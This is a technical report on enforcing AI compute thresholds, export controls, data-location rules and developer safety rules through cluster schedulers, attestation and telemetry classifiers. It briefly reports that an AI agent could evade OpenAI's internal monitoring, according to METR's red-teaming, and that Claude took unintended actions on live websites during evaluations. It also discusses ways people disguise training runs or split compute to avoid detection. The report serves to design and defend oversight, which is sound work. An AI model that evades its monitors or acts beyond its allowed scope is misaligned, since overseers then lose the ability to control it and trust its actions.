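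Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, proposed that cloud providers keep such totals for each customer. Providers already record accelerator-hours and chip types for billing, so they could do this without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and Egan suggested warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They had the 10^26 threshold of the revoked US order in mind, but the method works for any figure. Applied to the ten jobs and the EU threshold, it gives:

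| Jobs completed | Running total (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 × 10^24 | 10% | None |
| 5 | 5.13 × 10^24 | 51% | Warning at 50% |
| 8 | 8.20 × 10^24 | 82% | Warning at 80% |
| 9 | 9.23 × 10^24 | 92% | None |
| 10 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 103% | Over the threshold |

If the true total could be 30% higher than the estimate, it might pass 10^25 when the estimate is 7.7 × 10^24. An operator who wants to allow for this should move the second warning from 80% to about 77%.

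A total of completed work reveals the crossing only after it has happened, about three quarters of the way through the tenth job. To prevent it, the operator has to add the jobs that are still running and the one that is asking to start:

projected total = measured FLOP of finished jobs + ceilings of running jobs + ceiling of the new job

Each job in the example has a ceiling of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company submits the jobs one after another, the operator can replace each ceiling with the measured amount when a job ends. The check then holds the ninth job, because the measured compute of the first eight plus the ninth's ceiling comes to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company starts all ten at once to train several versions of the model, the check holds the fourth. In both cases the hold comes before the real total reaches the threshold, so someone has to review jobs that might have been harmless.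 A better estimate of utilisation would reduce these early holds.

Here is the core of the check in Rego, for a decision point that receives the totals as data:

```rego
ceiling := job.accelerators * job.seconds * data.peak_flops[job.accelerator_type]

within_limit if {
    model := data.models[job.model_id]
    model.used + model.reserved + ceiling <= 1e25
}

violation contains {"msg": "This job could take the model past 10^25 FLOP."} if {
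    not within_limit
}
```

- `ceiling` multiplies the number of accelerators, the time limit and the peak speed.
- `used` is the measured computation of the model's finished jobs, and `reserved` is the sum of the ceilings of its running jobs.
- As in the safer version of the plan check, missing data leads to a refusal, here if the engineer names a model that is not in the records.

Two jobs checked at the same time could each pass against the same total and together exceed the limit. To prevent this, the operator can reserve the maximum each job may use before it starts and return the unused part afterwards, much as PrivateKube does with privacy budgets.

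The operator also has to choose whether to total computation by model or by customer. The EU threshold applies to a model, so a developer should keep a total for each model on its own cluster. A cloud provider usually cannot see which model a customer is training, so it has to add up all the customer's computation. Heim and Egan call this total a first filter, because the customer may have spread the computation over several models or used it for inference. If each of the ten jobs trained a different model from scratch, the customer's total would pass 10^25 even though no single model came close.

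Once a company decides to run all ten jobs in a planned series, it knows that the model will probably cross the threshold, and the two weeks for notifying the Commission may already have started. It should therefore not wait for the scheduler to detect the crossing. The training plan that the example rule requires is a good place to record the expected total. The scheduler can then subtract each job's compute from the plan's allowance and hold any job that would exceed what is left.

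### Totals across several providers

A customer can keep its total at each cloud provider low by splitting the jobs between providers. If the company runs five of the ten jobs at one provider and five at another, each provider records 5.13 × 10^24 FLOP. Both issue the 50% warning, but neither sees that the model's total has crossed 10^25 FLOP.

In banking, splitting a transaction to stay below a reporting limit is called structuring. Heim and Egan recommend that cloud providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Each provider makes a list of such customers, and the method reveals only the names that are on both lists. In the example, both providers would learn that the company is also a heavy user elsewhere, and could then ask the company about its total use.

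The lists have to begin well below the threshold. If the company spreads the jobs over three providers, with four at one and three at each of the others, no provider records more than 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would be left out of lists that start at 50% of the threshold. Starting at 30% would include it at all three providers, but also more customers who have nothing to do with large training runs. The providers also have to recognise the customer under the same name, which is difficult if it signs each contract through a different subsidiary.

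The company itself can still comply with the AI Act. It knows which clouds it uses, and it is responsible for monitoring the total. As with privacy budgets, it needs one record that all its clusters share. Checking a customer's total independently is harder for a cloud provider or regulator.

### Who the customer is

US export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), are the main example of rules that depend on the customer. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country on the D:5 list, which includes China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located.

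Renting out access to the chips can also require a licence. A policy statement from BIS (2025) covers the training of AI models for companies with headquarters in these places. Exporters who supply chips for such training, and any "US person" who supports it, may need a licence if they know that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. A company cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out, which BIS calls "self-blinding".

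BIS broadened the rules on renting computing power on 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim final rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, describes new controls on advanced chips and on certain activities of foreign data centres that involve remote access to computing power. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the rule as a way to restrict China's access to advanced computing. An operator with data centres outside the United States should read the rule's text to find out whether it must check each customer, each job or both.

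For a scheduler, these rules translate into a handful of fields:

- the account that submits the job, and the company that holds the account
- the location of that company's headquarters and of its ultimate parent's
- the accelerator model, because the controls cover only advanced chips
- the country where the machines are
- the customer's stated purpose and the end user of the model

The job description usually contains only the account and the accelerator model, so the rest has to come from the operator's records about the customer. Suppose a company registered in Singapore submits the example job, and its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A policy that compares only the customer's country with a list would let the job through. The operator has to store the parent's headquarters country as a separate field and test both countries.

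Filling in these records takes much longer than a webhook can wait. Banks verify who a client is before doing business, a procedure called know-your-customer (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers do the same for large users of computation. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they added that providers should identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because a shell company could otherwise hide them. BIS guidance also advises companies to obtain a certificate from each customer that names the end user and the intended use.

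It makes sense to investigate a customer when it opens an account or asks for a large allocation, and then check only the result of that review when it submits a job. The policy can look up whether the review is complete and still valid, and which chips the customer may use. If the review has expired, the operator can hold the job while staff renew it. If the customer's parent company changes during a ten-day run, an admission check in Kueue could evict the job.

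Heim and Egan would require KYC only once a customer's usage reaches the threshold, and would cut off customers who don't complete it. This spares small customers the paperwork. But it would not be enough for an operator whose duty depends on where the customer is headquartered or what the customer will use the compute for, because such a rule can also cover small jobs.

A policy engine can find the word "China" in a record, but it cannot answer some legal questions, such as whether the operator "knows" that a model will have a military use. That depends on what the customer has told the sales team, what is in the contract and which warning signs staff have noticed. The policy can at most pass the job to a person who has this information. The operator should also make sure that someone reads the system's warnings, because if the system flags a customer and runs the job anyway, the log might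 later serve as evidence that the company knew.

Resale creates another gap, because if a customer rents 512 accelerators and lets another company use them, the scheduler can check only the customer's account. The operator can forbid this by contract or require the customer to name its own users, but the job description won't identify any user the customer leaves out. A June 2026 bill would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

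### Where the data and the machines are

Location rules can come from privacy law, export controls or a customer's contract. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations send personal data out of the EU only under certain conditions. A hospital's contract may be stricter and require patient data to stay on the hospital's own machines. These duties fall mainly on the organisations that control or process the data, which may include the cloud operator.

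A scheduler is well placed to apply such rules because it chooses the machines. The usual method is to attach labels to both the machines and the jobs and place a job only where they match. Spinner, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe a platform for building data analysis applications that works this way:

1. Administrators label every machine environment, service, workflow and application. The labels cover the legal jurisdiction of the data, its confidentiality, the hardware, compliance with particular regulations, and whether a program needs outside network access.
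2. An application or workflow lists the constraints that everything beneath it must satisfy. The platform stores this list with the workflow and keeps old versions, so an auditor can see which constraints applied to a past run.
3. When it schedules the work, the platform compares the constraints with the labels of the services and machines.
4. If nothing satisfies a constraint, the platform blocks the work and reports an error. It does not fall back on a machine that breaks the rule.

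In one example, a medical application has a label for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The platform then lets the application use only services with the same label and runs it only on secure machines at the organisation's own site.

Kubernetes has the basic mechanism built in. For the example job, the pod template could include this:

```yaml
nodeSelector:
  example.com/data-jurisdiction: eu
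```

The Kubernetes scheduler will then place the job's pods only on machines with that label. If the cluster has 100 free machines but only 63 of them are in the EU, the job cannot get the 64 machines it needs. Kubernetes leaves pods that do not fit pending, whereas BONSAI reports an error. Waiting makes sense if another EU machine will become free, but if the cluster has only 63 EU machines in total, the job will never run, and the engineer should be told so when submitting it.

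A job with no label can run anywhere, so the operator should not rely on engineers to remember the label. When a job is submitted, a changing check could look up its dataset in a register and add the line above if the data has to stay in the EU. A validating check could then refuse any job whose dataset is missing from the register. The machine labels need protection too, because anyone who can relabel a machine outside the EU as "eu" can defeat the rule.

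The labels control where the program runs, but not everywhere its data goes. The example job might save checkpoints to a storage service in another country and send logs to a monitoring company elsewhere. An engineer abroad could open the data remotely, or the program could send data to an outside service after it starts. BONSAI's labels cover some of this because they include a program's need for outside connections, but the operator still has to enforce the restriction in the network and the storage system.

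The scheduler also cannot decide whether a transfer is lawful. Under the GDPR, that may depend on the country, the contract and whether the data still identifies anyone. A lawyer has to turn the answer into a list of permitted locations for each dataset, which the scheduler can then apply. The BONSAI paper evaluates its design through case studies in building applications, which are evidence that the design is workable but not that it would withstand a user who deliberately mislabelled data.

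### A developer's own safety rules

AI developers also set rules for themselves, and these can be easier to turn into checks because the developer chooses the wording and controls the machines. Two examples date from October 2026. Both companies may apply their rules by means other than a scheduler, so the checks below show how an operator could express similar rules.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) reported that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives scores for its actions and learns to earn higher ones. An operator with a similar rule would need to record each job's purpose, its starting model, and whether it includes the monitoring software. The scheduler could then refuse any reinforcement learning job that starts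 from a model on the operator's list of covered models and has no monitor.

The phrase "at least as capable as" causes the most difficulty. A scheduler cannot measure capability, so staff have to keep a list of the models that qualify. A training run may save a new checkpoint every few hours, and none would be on the list at first. The policy should therefore treat a checkpoint as covered if its parent is covered, and treat any model of unknown origin as covered too.

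A check at submission also shows only that the monitor is part of the job. The monitor could still crash on day three or miss what it should detect. To catch a crash, the operator could use an admission check that evicts the job if the monitor stops reporting. To find out whether the monitor detects what it should, people have to test it by trying to get around it. METR (October 2026) did this in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* and reported several ways an AI agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July.

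Anthropic's rule concerns network access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An operator could apply the same restriction in two steps. At submission, a changing check adds a "no-internet" label to every job whose purpose is evaluation, and a validating check prevents anyone from removing it. The cluster's network then blocks outside connections from any pod with that label. Kubernetes network policies can select pods by label, but they only work if the cluster's networking software enforces them.

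If an engineer labels an evaluation as "training", the job keeps its internet access. The operator can close this gap by blocking internet access for every job unless its purpose is on an approved list. Indirect routes to the internet are harder to find. An evaluation program without internet access may send its questions to a model on another cluster, and that model may have a web browsing tool. The rule therefore has to cover both the evaluation job and the cluster that serves the model.

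If a company has promised to complete safety tests before further training, the policy could look up the example job's starting model in a register of test results and hold the job if a required result is missing or too old. It can also compare a score with a limit the company set in advance. If the company has promised only to "consider" the results before continuing, the policy can require no more than a record that a named person has considered them.

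## Evidence that a job is what it declares

A policy tests a description of the job, and most of that description comes from the engineer who wants to run it. A job with a false label, or with a genuine plan attached to a different program, can therefore pass every check. To catch such jobs, the operator needs evidence that the engineer cannot simply type in.

The table lists four kinds, roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

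| Evidence | What it establishes about the example job | Who could still falsify it | When the operator has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's label | What the engineer claims the job is | The engineer | At submission |
| Signed build record | Which source code the program came from | Someone who controls the build system or its signing key | At submission |
| Hardware attestation | Which software the machines loaded, and that the accelerators are genuine | Someone with physical access to the machines | After the machines start, before the program receives its secrets |
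| Measurement | What kind of work the accelerators are doing | Someone who can alter the readings or disguise the work | While the job runs |

### One record of what was asked and granted

A label is weak evidence of what a job does, but it is worth collecting. Most users are honest, and a false label at least leaves a record of what a named person claimed.

The system can also change an honest description after the engineer submits it. Suppose the engineer requests 512 accelerators without a time limit, and a check that modifies jobs sets the limit to ten days. The stored job then shows a ten-day limit, and an auditor would have to search the logs to learn that the engineer never chose it.

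Tallam (2026), in *Execution Envelopes*, proposes keeping both versions in one internal record, the execution envelope. It has seven groups of fields, which the example job might fill in like this:

| Group | Example job |
|---|---|
| Caller | The engineer, the team, the request number and the time |
| Execution | A fine-tuning job from the training service |
| Scope | The project it belongs to |
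| Governance | The plan identifier and the level of logging required |
| Requested resources | 512 accelerators, no time limit |
| Granted resources | 512 accelerators, ten days |
| Resolution | The cluster and queue that took the job |

The system fills in the first five groups at admission, and nobody may overwrite them afterwards. After validating the request, it adds what it granted. Later it adds either the identity of the running job or, if the job failed, the stage and reason. A failed job keeps its envelope, so an auditor can tell a job that never received machines from one that received them and then crashed.

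The envelope describes a job but does not schedule or authorise it, and Tallam warns against treating it as a permission. The paper works through the design for deploying a finished model, where the request already includes detailed resource fields, and proposes tests but reports no results. A training service would need its own version. For compliance, the envelope could be most useful as a place to attach stronger evidence, since a build record, an attestation report and later measurements could all carry the same request number.

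### Build records at Google

Google has long checked how its engineers wrote and built a program before Borg, its cluster manager, runs it. The system is called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Google built it to limit what one employee acting alone, or an attacker with that employee's account, could do with user data. Google describes the process as it stood in May 2024:

1. **Code review.** At least one engineer other than the author has to approve each change to the code.
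2. **Signed build record.** An isolated build system compiles the code and signs a record of what it did, known as provenance. The record lists the sources, the other software they depend on, the build settings and a hash of the finished program. If someone alters the program, its hash no longer matches.
3. **Deployment.** The program goes into a container image, and an engineer or another service submits it to Borg as a job.
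4. **The check before credentials.** Each job runs under the identity of a service, and each service has a policy. Borg's central controller consults BAB, and issues the job's certificate only if the job satisfies the policy. The job needs this certificate to prove its identity to other services. Borg does not start a job that fails, even if the person deploying it has permission to deploy.
5. **Rechecking.** At least once a day, BAB compares the jobs that have started with the current policies and notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies.
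6. **Emergency override.** A developer can bypass the check with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service.

The owners of a service write its policy, and changes to it go through code review too. By default, Google must be able to trace the job's code to readable sources, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from an approved place in the repository, and the job's configuration, including every command-line setting, must also have gone through code review. Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn BAB off, and a few others have approved exceptions.

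The check is harder to avoid if credentials depend on it. In the example, the company could keep its model weights and training data in a storage service that accepts only certificates issued after the plan check. Someone who bypassed the orchestrator and started the program by hand on all 64 machines could not then load the model.

The daily recheck is slower and milder than a Kueue admission check, which can evict a job. If the company withdrew the example job's plan just after a recheck, the job could use another 12,288 accelerator-hours before the next one, and the owners would then only receive a notice. That may be reasonable for a service such as web search, where stopping a job could cause an outage. Eviction does less damage to a training run, which can usually resume from a checkpoint.

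Google sells a version of the system to its cloud customers. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) explains that each stage, such as the build, the vulnerability scan and the quality test, signs its own attestation for the container. If the policy requires all the signatures, an attacker who takes over the scanner still lacks the other signatures. Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, so such checks can evidently work at very large scale.

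They also report that Google began by logging violations without blocking anything, and that its operations staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects after only a brief trial to confirm that the rules are correct. An operator who tries the example rule in audit mode should therefore set a date for switching it to refusal.

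Google gives iterative development of machine-learning code as an example of work that does "not lend itself well" to human review before deployment. It mentions alternative controls but doesn't specify them. This limitation is serious for AI clusters because much of what they run is iterative machine-learning work.

A researcher may change one setting, train for an hour, look at the result and change the setting again. Under BAB's default policy, each new value would need a colleague's approval, because the settings count as configuration. A team that makes 40 such runs a day would need 40 approvals. The colleague would also learn little from reading the new value, since the purpose of the run is usually to find out what effect it has.

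The operator could let small experiments run unreviewed code and require a reviewed, signed build for any job above 256 accelerators. A two-hour review is a minor delay for a ten-day run. The small experiments would still need access to valuable weights, so the operator should limit where those experiments can send data.

### Signed models and AI bills of materials

A build record identifies the program, but a fine-tuning program can usually train many models on many datasets. The same reviewed and signed container could produce a customer-service assistant or a tool for finding software flaws, so the operator also needs to know which model and data the job uses.

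In model signing, the publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the model and whether the files have changed since. In the example, the approved plan could include the hash of the starting model's manifest, and the policy could compare it with the hash in the job description.

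That comparison still tests only a description, because the engineer could enter the approved hash and then load different weights. Software on the machines has to hash the actual files before training starts and stop the job if the result does not match the approved hash. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so hashing it at 1 GB per second would take a little over two minutes.

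A valid signature does not show that a model is safe or that its publisher trained it lawfully. To assess either, the operator needs information about the model's history, which an AI bill of materials can provide. This is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, training software and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two open formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, also have fields for models and datasets.

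Such a list could provide information for a threshold check (the base model, its developer and the computation used so far) and for a location check (the datasets).

But a signature on the list shows only who vouches for it. If the author leaves out a dataset, the list will still look complete. A record written by the training system itself is safer. When a job ends, the system can sign a statement containing the hashes of the starting model, the program, the data and the new model. This applies the idea of a build record to training.

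If every job produced such a statement, a policy check could trace any checkpoint back through its ancestors. Staff could then apply a rule to a model and everything trained from it without listing each checkpoint. The trace fails if someone copies the weights to another cluster, trains them there and brings the result back. The policy should therefore require the scheduler to hold any large job that starts from a model with no recorded history.

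### What hardware attestation adds

Build records and signed models identify the files that should run. Hardware attestation provides evidence of what a particular machine has loaded. It relies on trusted execution environments, which block access by the machine's owner. On current servers, the environment usually covers a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. AMD and Intel processors can create one, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can join it.

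For the example job, the process would run as follows:

1. The scheduler places the job, and each machine starts a confidential virtual machine. Before its operating system runs, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the hash. The GPU signs a separate report with a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip. According to NVIDIA, the GPU's report proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.
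3. A verification service compares the reports with the expected values.
4. If they match, a key service sends secrets into the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts the model weights.

This check can't inform the decision to admit a job, because the machines must already be running. It can still stop the job from doing anything useful, since the weights stay encrypted until all 64 machines pass, and one failure keeps the other 63 waiting.

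In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a version of Kubernetes built around attestation. All three work for Confidential.ai, which develops the system. They treat the Kubernetes control plane, including the API server, as untrusted. Software on each attested machine therefore checks every container image against a signed list of permitted images, and rejects any other image even if the control plane requests it. Even an administrator who deleted all the admission policies could not use Kubernetes to run an unlisted program on these machines.

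In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, an agent inside the virtual machine enforces a policy written in Rego and blocks unauthorised commands from outside. An administrator could not, for example, open a command line inside the running job and start another program.

Attestation leaves several things open, however:

- **Settings from the orchestrator.** According to NVIDIA, environment variables and ConfigMaps that the orchestrator supplies remain untrusted unless the key service provides them as sealed secrets. If the example job reads the name of its dataset from an ordinary environment variable, someone who controls the cluster could switch datasets without changing the attested software.
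- **Later changes.** NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A clean report from Monday does not rule out that someone exploited a flaw in the program on Thursday.
- **Physical access.** Both designs assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. Asad and colleagues cite three attacks from 2024 and 2025 that defeated current protections on machines the attacker could physically reach.

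The physical limit affects who can rely on the evidence. A customer who rents machines from a large cloud company may trust its data-centre security. A regulator checking the same company has less reason to rely on that security, because the company has unlimited access to its own hardware.

Confidential mode is designed to hide a job from whoever runs the machines, so an operator that offers it can no longer inspect customers' programs directly. Instead, the operator has to rely on a program's hash matching that of software it has approved. A customer with a private training program would first have to let the operator, or someone both sides trust, examine it.

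### Attestation across many accelerators

The example job needs 512 accelerators to work together, and confidential mode began with one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that when a job combined several of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them, was unprotected. NVIDIA has since enlarged the protected group:

| Hardware | Largest group that NVIDIA describes | Traffic between its GPUs | Groups needed for 512 accelerators |
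|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Eight GPUs and four switches | Not encrypted | 64 |
| B200 and B300 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted | 64 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Protection extends across the rack | 8 |

For the H100 and H200, NVIDIA left out encryption between GPUs to improve performance, though attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. If a job uses several GPUs on a machine, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all of that machine's GPUs to belong to one confidential virtual machine. On eight-GPU machines, the example job would therefore run as 64 virtual machines, each with its own attestation.

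NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the full rack for its newer Vera Rubin system. The example job would need eight of these racks, because seven hold only 504 GPUs. Amazon's cloud made the system generally available on 1 December 2026, according to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026). A customer who needs attestation should confirm that the cloud provider offers confidential mode on these racks, because a provider can rent out the hardware without it.

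To verify one job from sixty-four valid reports, the verifier must also establish that the reports come from the machines doing the work and that those machines are connected only to each other. In a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to attesting many machines together. The open problems they listed included binding separate parts into one trusted system, inconsistent implementations, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

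Confidential mode also slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without it on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. With it on, training took about 10 to 13% longer in the number format they recommend and 24% longer in a less precise one. The extra time came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange, while the calculations ran at almost full speed.

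If the example job needed the full ten days without confidential mode, a slowdown of 10 to 13% would add 24 to 31 hours, or roughly 12,300 to 16,000 accelerator-hours. The orchestrator would evict the job at the ten-day limit, before it finished. An operator who requires confidential mode should therefore allow for the slowdown when approving the time limit.

The real slowdown could be much larger, because Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine, while the example job exchanges results among 64 machines at every step. Normally, a GPU can send data straight to the network. Confidential mode blocks this on the hardware they tested, so the data must pass through CPU memory on both the sending and receiving machines. An emerging standard for connecting devices securely could make this unnecessary, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

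NVIDIA's own figure of up to 98% of normal performance is for inference. In its tests on a B300 system, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5%. So attestation currently looks practical for serving models and for training on a single machine. For a job like the example, the operator should run a short test across several machines before requiring attestation.

### Measuring the running job

An operator can also check the accelerators for physical signs of training. Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because after the model processes the text, the program has to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. Working this out takes about twice as much computation as processing the text.

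Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used this difference in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. It uses nine readings, taken once a second, that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings do not directly expose the model's weights or data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job.

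The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations and video processing. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on runs not used to build it. It correctly identified 98.90% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training.

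A threshold on a single measurement would not have reliably separated training from inference. In a separate test of 286 inference set-ups, about 35% performed as many calculations per byte moved from memory, a standard measure, as is typical of training. The classifier therefore also uses patterns over time, such as how regularly the power draw rises and falls.

About half of the training runs were deliberately disguised. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on. That average includes attacks by someone who knew how the classifier worked, and it detected only 43% of the training in the hardest of these. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because large training runs need many.

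These results may not carry over to a busy commercial cluster. The largest runs used eight GPUs in one machine, so the data included no job as large as the example. The study also left out some common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once and large-scale data processing. The classifier could confuse these with training at a rate higher than the reported 3.06%.

**Whether the readings are genuine.** The classifier needs unaltered readings. A cloud provider can usually collect them from its own machines, where a customer controls only the rented software. Confidential mode complicates this. NVIDIA lists its GPU monitoring agent among the software for ordinary machines but not for confidential ones, and Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs. The operator could require a monitoring program inside the confidential virtual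 machine and use attestation to confirm that it loaded.

A regulator has a harder problem, because a company that owns the machines could report false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested an alternative that does not depend on the company's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

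The researchers then recorded 680 traces of training disguised by four methods. When trained on three methods and tested on the fourth, the classifier caught at least 99% of cases for every method but one. For that method, it caught 48 to 88%, and an additional rule raised detection to at least 98%. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings that had not been used to tune it. Where the researchers measured the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so someone hiding a large run would need considerably more machines or time.

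Each probe measures a single GPU, and somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Checking all of the example job would take 512 probes, though a regulator might accept a random sample. Cheaper equipment may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 data points. All of these results come from one GPU, so they don't show how well the method works on another GPU model or even another H200.

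Both classifiers can only indicate whether a job is training. The company already declares the example job as training, so confirming this adds nothing. Neither method can identify which model the company is training or on what data. The classifiers are useful mainly for jobs that users declare as something else, such as inference, which does not usually count towards a compute threshold.

### Why most flags can be wrong

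Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a cloud provider checks 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 50 of them are in fact training. Using Rahman and Tajdari's rates, and assuming one verdict per job, the provider would get:

| | Undeclared training | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 304 | 353 |
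| Not flagged | 1 | 9,646 | 9,647 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 49 of the 353 flags are correct, or about 14%. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are undeclared training, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of other jobs that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

In the study, about 97% of the flags were correct, because training made up 62% of the runs, compared with 0.5% of the jobs in the example. If 500 of the 10,000 jobs in the example were undeclared training, about 63% of the flags would be correct, and if only five were, less than 2% would be.

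Assuming one verdict per job is also generous. The published rates are for 30-second windows, and a ten-day job contains 28,800 of them. If errors occurred independently, an honest job would have about a 98% chance of at least one false flag in its first hour. The provider should therefore combine many windows, for example by flagging a job only if most of the windows in an hour look like training. This would remove occasional errors, but not those caused by a program that resembles training throughout.

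The classifier outputs a probability, so the provider can also choose a stricter cut-off. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to 0.5%, with no loss of detection, for about half of the flags to be correct. In practice, a stricter cut-off would miss more of the 50 undeclared runs.

A follow-up test helps more if its errors are unrelated to those of the original. If such a test had the same error rates as the original and examined only the 353 flagged jobs, it would confirm about 48 of the undeclared runs and wrongly confirm about nine other jobs, so roughly 84% of the remaining flags would be correct. A power probe would probably do worse, because the original classifier also relies on power draw and the two could make the same mistakes.

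Measurement can only begin once a job is running, so it can lead operators to evict a job but not to refuse it at admission. Evicting every flagged job automatically would stop about six correctly declared jobs for each undeclared training run. It makes more sense to have staff review the flags, starting with the largest jobs. During an hour's delay for review, a job the size of the example would use only 512 accelerator-hours, or 0.4% of the full run.

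The reviewer can then check the other kinds of evidence. If a signed build record shows that the flagged program is a standard inference server with no training code, the flag is probably a false alarm. If the program has no build record and the customer cannot explain the readings, the provider has much better grounds for stopping the job.

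## Keeping the checks up to date

A check can be right on the day the operator installs it and wrong a month later, even if nobody has touched it. It depends on five things that change at different speeds:

- The law. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.
- The lists and thresholds that the law refers to. On the Entity List, for example, BIS names foreign companies that exporters may supply with controlled goods only under a licence. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) reported in November 2025 that one Chinese entity had come off the list.
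- The policy code. SchedMD's *Slurm CUG 2026* (2026) describes an option that returns a job to the queue on an expedited basis, and suggests that operators consider limiting it in their job_submit script.
- The orchestrator. Garey (2025) announced Slurm 25.11 on 6 November 2025.
- The jobs already running. The US rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already served the customers it covers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

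When a company leaves the Entity List, someone has to correct a record, but the code that runs the checks doesn't need to change. The code does need to change when a new Slurm version renames a field, even though the law is the same.

### How the rules have moved

The US reporting threshold lasted less than 15 months. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 Gbit/s. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). It expected to update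 the technical thresholds as the technology advanced. Four months later, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order.

An operator who had built a hold at 10^26 FLOP would have kept delaying jobs for a report that the order no longer required. Removing only the hold was better than deleting the whole check, because the running total is also useful for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

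The rule on affiliates of listed companies has changed status more often. It extends the restrictions on a listed company to any company it at least half-owns. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce.

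In August 2025, a company's listing did not cover a customer that was 60% owned by that company. The listing did cover such a customer in October, but no longer did in December. It still does not in early December 2026, but it could again in January 2027.

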